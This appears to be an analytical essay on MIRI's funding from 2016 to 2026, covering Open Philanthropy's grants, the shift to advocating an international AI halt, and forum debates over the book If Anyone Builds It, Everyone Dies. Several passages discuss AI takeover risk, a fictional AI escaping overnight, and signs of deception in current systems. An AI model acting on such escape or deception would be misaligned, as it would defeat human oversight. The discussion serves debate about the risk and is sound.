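MIRI's annual budget was about $2 million. Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this, mainly because of doubts about the research, and gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Its staff thought they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it.

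Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making a grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. Open Philanthropy expected a grant to bring more people and a wider range of ideas into a neglected field. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its technical judgment, especially because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

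Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it. MIRI's staff also had very little practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

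Some effective altruists took the review as a warning. One critic on the EA Forum asked how MIRI could persuade the wider AI field if it could not persuade Dewey. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. MIRI's autumn fundraiser brought in $589,248, short of its $750,000 target, though later gifts made up the difference. Soares worried that donors might be leaving MIRI's funding to Open Philanthropy, or treating the review as advice to give less. That would have been a misreading, because that winter Dewey and Beckstead both included MIRI in a list of ten reasonably strong options for individual donors.

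### Logical induction and the 2017 increase

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the earlier rate, and Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding and who was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

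One favourable opinion is a narrow basis for such an increase, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make a comparable grant on that basis alone. Most of its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement. The critic on the EA Forum lost his bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI.

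Dewey had estimated that chance a few months earlier. He thought that if highly reliable agent design matured while researchers did little other alignment work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for other research, and considered this the relevant figure for a funder.

His first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped engineers find or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI, a well-known description of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power, had inspired some researchers but had not been applied in practice. Even a correct theory might need too much computing power to use, or be too unlike the way neural networks work.

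He also expected a promising approach to have won more support among AI researchers. But he recognised that MIRI's isolation and unusual style could hide good work, since he believed its work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. However, several philosophers who had studied the decision theory work seriously had told him it was good, and he had no similar evidence for the rest of the agenda.

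The fall from 20% to 10% came from a rival approach, based largely on Christiano's ideas, in which an AI system learns to reason from human examples and feedback. Such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a crude understanding would include the fact that people do not want to be killed or manipulated. It could also check with people when it was unsure. Dewey thought an approach like this would probably work, and would leave little for MIRI's theory to add.

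Soares replied that small early design choices can cause lasting trouble. In the 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He thought alignment might be similarly hard to add to a finished system. He compared MIRI's research to the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose basic theories helped later engineers with problems the three men had not foreseen. Dewey asked which failures MIRI's research would prevent. Soares answered that it should help with many of them by making AI easier to understand, but that research problems usually did not correspond one-to-one with failures.

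Dewey still wanted some of this research to continue, because few others would fund it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size to test whether the approach was promising, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. His estimate therefore supports steady funding better than an increase.

### The committee and the later grants

Open Philanthropy made two more general support grants to MIRI, in 2019 and 2020. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and it published no new assessment of the research.

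| Year | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the research review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff judgement after the review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of committee votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of committee votes |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

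The 2019 figure in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) includes money added that November. The table omits a separate $150,000 grant for retraining people to work on AI safety. Even with that grant, the total is about $1.1 million less than the $15.9 million on MIRI's donor list.

The 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI about $4.4 million a year. MIRI (2020) expected this to cover roughly 60% of its budget, which implies spending of more than $7 million a year, over three times what it spent in 2016.

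Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives a lower figure for the same grant, $6,243,750. The difference equals the $1.46 million that Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to contribute through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership without receiving any of his money, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures, paid for the whole grant. Good Ventures' figure therefore probably reflects the original plan.

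The committee that set these amounts consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from several organisations, discussed the organisations, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. If three members proposed $1 million, $2 million and $6 million for a charity, it would receive $3 million, even though two of them had proposed less. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgement and avoid funding only what a majority liked.

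Open Philanthropy introduced the committee because it was unsure how much to give these organisations and thought it was not overseeing them closely enough. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. The detailed public assessments of MIRI dated from 2016 and 2017, so a donor would have been wrong to treat the $7.7 million grant as a new endorsement of its research. Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in February 2022.

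In 2018 MIRI began keeping most of its new research private by default, which left donors with less information to judge it for themselves. Larks, an EA Forum writer who compares AI safety charities every year, had given to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. In the 2018 comparison, Larks decided against donating, mainly because MIRI no longer disclosed enough to evaluate, but also because it already had a large budget and reserves.

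## Funding MIRI as an advocacy group, 2020 to 2026

In 2017, MIRI started the private research that Larks could not evaluate. MIRI wanted to find a way of building advanced AI that people could understand and align, without using gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before someone else built advanced AI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others looked for new ideas.

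MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) quotes his claim that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard".

After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, policymakers began to discuss human extinction, and this gave MIRI some hope that governments would act. In 2023 it adopted three aims: securing an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, communicating with the public, and doing research, which would probably get a lower priority than the other two. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Soares and Yudkowsky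 hope humanity will use such a halt to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment.

Several readers on the EA Forum welcomed the change, and one called it rational, timely and humble. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical research. A third asked why an organisation that wanted to persuade governments published its main views on *LessWrong* instead of in journals or newspapers. The slow pace of journals is a weak explanation, since MIRI had held these views for decades.

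By late 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a governance team that had drafted an international agreement and was studying how countries could monitor the chips used to develop AI. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and won endorsements from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had told its staff the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but considered it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Donors cannot check these private remarks, and a treaty would require much more than a change in some politicians' thinking.

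### Why MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025

At the end of 2020 MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to present to donors and had already received plenty of money. Besides Open Philanthropy's grants, it had received $903,000 from SFF and about $1.1 million from other contributors that year. MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) lists smaller grants, including $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on humanity's survival, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

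Two much larger gifts followed in May 2021, both in cryptocurrency. An anonymous investor donated tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The same person had given $1.01 million in 2017, which brought the donor's total to about $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy has given. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the new gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Buterin then surprised MIRI with a gift of ether worth $4,378,159.

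The two gifts totaled about $20 million, or nearly three years of spending at MIRI's 2025 rate. MIRI's expenses had also fallen, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, because it had cut back its research. It planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped the plan when it found it would end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Gains on its investments in stocks and bonds had contributed to that balance.

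People who gave to MIRI in 2020 and 2021 were supporting an organisation that did alignment research and was openly looking for a new direction. Some of their money was still unspent when MIRI turned to advocacy, so it helped pay for a campaign that did not exist when they gave. Donors who give without restrictions accept this possibility. But because MIRI had these reserves, for several years it did not have to find out whether anyone would fund the new strategy, and in December 2024 MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of its earlier funders would support it.

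### The December 2025 fundraiser and the gifts of early 2026

MIRI aims to hold two years of expenses in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it wanted $16 million, and it was on course to end 2025 with $10 million. It therefore set a fundraising target of $6 million. SFF promised to match the first $1.6 million donated before the end of the year, so donors needed to give $4.4 million to reach the target.

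Donations came in slowly. Partway through December the total was $547,024, half of it matching money, and *LessWrong* readers worried that MIRI would lose most of the match. Someone who worked part-time for SFF explained that any unused matching money would go back to Jaan Tallinn, so donors were bringing MIRI extra money. The same person guessed that if MIRI had not asked for a match, SFF would have given it somewhat less than $1.6 million outright.

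MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that about 350 donors gave $1,802,437. Of this, 71% ($1,287,584) arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day. With the full match, the total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the target. MIRI called this the best fundraising result in its history, although donors had given only 41% of the $4.4 million it wanted from them. It suggested that low cryptocurrency prices might have reduced donations.

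The 155 returning donors provided 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, and the 195 new donors gave about $3,500 each. MIRI kept some of its old supporters and found new ones after changing its strategy. But 350 people is a small base for an organisation that spends $8 million a year. Gifts on the scale of that December's would cover less than three months of its spending.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than five times as much as all 350 donors together. MIRI estimated that the fundraiser and these two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves.

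MIRI's announcement names only Moskovitz as the donor and gives no reasons for the gift. Moskovitz is also a main funder of Coefficient Giving, but the announcement does not mention that organisation. It is therefore not evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff reassessed MIRI or came to think better of it.

*One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a November 2026 *New York Times* article in which Moskovitz said that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and other leading developers should slow down and stop racing. He had been one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it. His views on AI fit a gift to MIRI, but he stated them about ten months afterwards and did not connect them with the gift. His call for companies to slow down is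 also weaker than MIRI's demand for an international halt.

The gifts reduced MIRI's immediate need for money from ordinary donors. In December 2025 it was $6 million short of its reserve target, and SFF matched donations dollar for dollar if they were made early enough. A few months later MIRI had well over $16 million and described its finances as very strong for the next few years. Unless it grows quickly, it now has much less room for more funding, in the sense GiveWell used for the bednet charity. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, an AI news and analysis channel, and published policy memos, including one that compiles Chinese statements in favour of international coordination.

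### The EA Forum debate on outputs and budgets

Under the fundraising post on the EA Forum, one reader asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and its budget for the past several years. The reader understood why MIRI might keep dangerous research secret, but thought secrecy was a poor way to raise money from the public. The reader added that even for secret projects, MIRI could publish the hours spent and whether the work was continuing.

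A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason. MIRI wants to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It is therefore asking for money only from people who are happy to fund varied experiments that will mostly fail. The employee thought donors who want to buy a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less money.

The critic was not satisfied, because plenty of other organisations take on varied projects or change direction and still explain their results to donors. Clean Air Task Force, for example, has run many political campaigns that had little in common. The critic wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they had cost.

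The employee's personal view was that the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI, and that the book was another slam dunk. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. The employee added that projects needed someone with a clear and ambitious vision, that smaller projects succeeded more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its own chances were usually about right.

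This answer is more candid than many charities would give, but it does not settle much. Open Philanthropy's advisors had judged Agent Foundations by whether it would make AI safer and found limited progress, while the employee judged it by its influence on other thinkers, so both judgements could be correct. The book's success also depends on the measure, since it was meant to change policy, not to sell copies. In another discussion, a MIRI staff member agreed that the book had so far had less visible impact than *AI 2027*, another group's scenario of how AI might develop, but was optimistic about the book's long-term influence.

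MIRI could support the claim about its estimates by publishing them. If it recorded a probability of success before each project and the result afterwards, donors could check whether about one in ten of the projects it had given a 10% chance succeeded, without MIRI having to promise that any particular one would. This would suit a high-risk organisation better than a conventional list of achievements.

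MIRI had published the range of its past expenses and a forecast for 2026 of $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the governance work counts as research, so the last figure is not a budget for alignment. Donors can see from these totals roughly how MIRI spends its money, but not what a given project cost or achieved. The employee explained that MIRI usually decides whether an idea is worth doing and then looks for the money, rather than dividing a fixed budget among projects.

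The employee also compared MIRI to the ship of Theseus, whose parts were all replaced over time, because different people have led its projects. That makes its history less useful as evidence, since neither the failure of a research programme nor an older success is much evidence of a new governance team's skill.

### The argument about neural networks

Another critic in the same discussion thought the problem was MIRI's judgement, and cited *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book. Collier points out that Yudkowsky's early writing was about hand-coded AI systems and that he was sceptical of neural networks for years, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks, yet it reaches the same conclusions he had reached before. She accuses him and Soares of being "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence does not change their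 minds. She also thinks the new technology could weaken their case, because today's systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking.

The forum critic also claimed that in about 2015 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, to beat neural networks. This claim did not hold up. Another reader found a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that the usual kind of symbolic system would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. In January 2026 the critic looked up the Facebook exchange behind the claim and admitted misremembering important details. Yudkowsky did doubt neural networks, but that does not show that he favoured symbolic AI.

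According to the MIRI employee, Yudkowsky's argument never depended on the type of AI. Any system able to end wars or invent treatments for ageing would have to be very capable, and far more possible systems with that ability would be indifferent to people than would care about them. The employee said neural networks add to the danger because developers train them instead of designing each part, and so understand them less. The employee compared facing such a system to playing chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, where a player can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

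The employee is right that a mistake about which technology would succeed does not refute an argument that applies to all of them. But the book's conclusion that powerful AI is almost certain to kill everyone is stronger than the claim that it will be hard to make safe, and supporting it requires facts about the technology. As a third participant objected, an unsafe AI might make a deal with people, or might want nothing at all and work as a tool. Whether training on human writing produces a system that cares about people depends on facts about neural networks that cannot be learned from chess. The employee pointed to the book's online supplement, which discusses the objection at length, and to signs of deception and unintended drives in current systems, which MIRI had long predicted.

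Collier also objected that the book's argument requires a sudden leap in AI ability. After *LessWrong* published a reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she accepted that she had overstated how sudden the leap must be. But she still thought the argument needed a sharp break between the first dangerous system and the ones before it, since the AI in the book's fictional scenario acquires the ability and the desire to escape overnight. Karnofsky had raised a similar objection in 2012. If abilities and bad behaviour appear gradually, people have more chances to notice a problem while they can still fix it.

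MIRI's doubts about neural networks probably affected how well it spent its donors' money, even if they did not affect its argument about danger. The research it abandoned in 2020 was an attempt to build AI on other foundations, and it could only have helped if those foundations had been ready in time. Open Philanthropy's advisors had raised much the same worry about Agent Foundations in 2016. MIRI's present campaign is less exposed to this kind of mistake, because a halt would apply to any method of building superintelligence.

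### What effective altruists said about the book

Many people who share MIRI's concern about AI disliked how Soares and Yudkowsky's book argued for it. A reviewer for the newsletter Transformer thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. In an EA Forum essay, one critic complained that it relied on metaphors and offered no theory that data could prove wrong.

The best-known critic was William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, who wrote a short review on Twitter. He objected to the book's comparison between training an AI and human evolution. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide the taste without the energy. The book argues that an AI may similarly come to want something very different from what its developers trained it to do. MacAskill thought the comparison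 was useful for explaining training to beginners but a poor guide to how hard alignment is, partly because developers can test an AI in many situations and evolution could not. One reader replied that developers cannot test it in the situations that matter most. Good behaviour by a system that cannot take control is indeed limited evidence of what it would do if it could.

MacAskill also thought that governments were extremely unlikely to agree to a halt and that a badly designed one could do harm. If only the leading companies stopped, others would catch up, and more companies would be competing when development resumed.

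*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, portrayed MacAskill as more or less asking governments to sit back and let companies build superintelligence. MacAskill responded that this portrayal was wrong. He put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He leaned slightly toward thinking that faster progress at the time was good, because society would wake up to the danger sooner.

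MacAskill also worried that the campaign might put off donors. A year earlier he had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled all philanthropic spending on AI safety to fund it. The person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, considered that a stupid and hopeless idea, and was annoyed to hear it again. MacAskill guessed that an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time* was largely responsible. This is only one anecdote, but Open Philanthropy had also worried in 2016 that MIRI's manner put people off the subject. MacAskill was undecided about whether the campaign did more good than harm overall.

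Buck Shlegeris, who used to work at MIRI, told Bensinger that his description of MacAskill was a straw man. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident, but noted that they all seemed to agree that the risk was serious, that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly and that governments should monitor the computing power used for AI. These points mattered far more to MIRI than whether catastrophe was 30% likely or almost certain. Shlegeris agreed that these points mattered most for decisions. But he thought reviewers were right to judge Soares and Yudkowsky's book by the much stronger claim they had chosen to build it around, that superintelligence built along current lines would almost certainly kill everyone.

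For a donor, Bensinger's point is more useful than the book's. A donor can support MIRI without being nearly certain of disaster, as long as they believe that a halt is worth pursuing and that MIRI helps to bring it about. MacAskill did not know anyone who put the risk at only 10% and still saw a global moratorium as the one workable way to reduce it. But people can support a halt without sharing MIRI's confidence. A detailed guide to AI charities, published on the EA Forum in November 2025, puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 50% and calls a global ban a bad plan that will probably fail, but better than the alternatives.

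The same guide rates MIRI highly. Its author had ranked MIRI second among possible recipients in 2015 and thought the book's launch had gone better than expected. He or she also preferred MIRI's policy research to any other organisation's, because it started from what would prevent extinction rather than what would make an interesting paper. But the author planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a small group that organises protests and letters to Congress, because no grantmaker supported it and no other group was running such letter campaigns.
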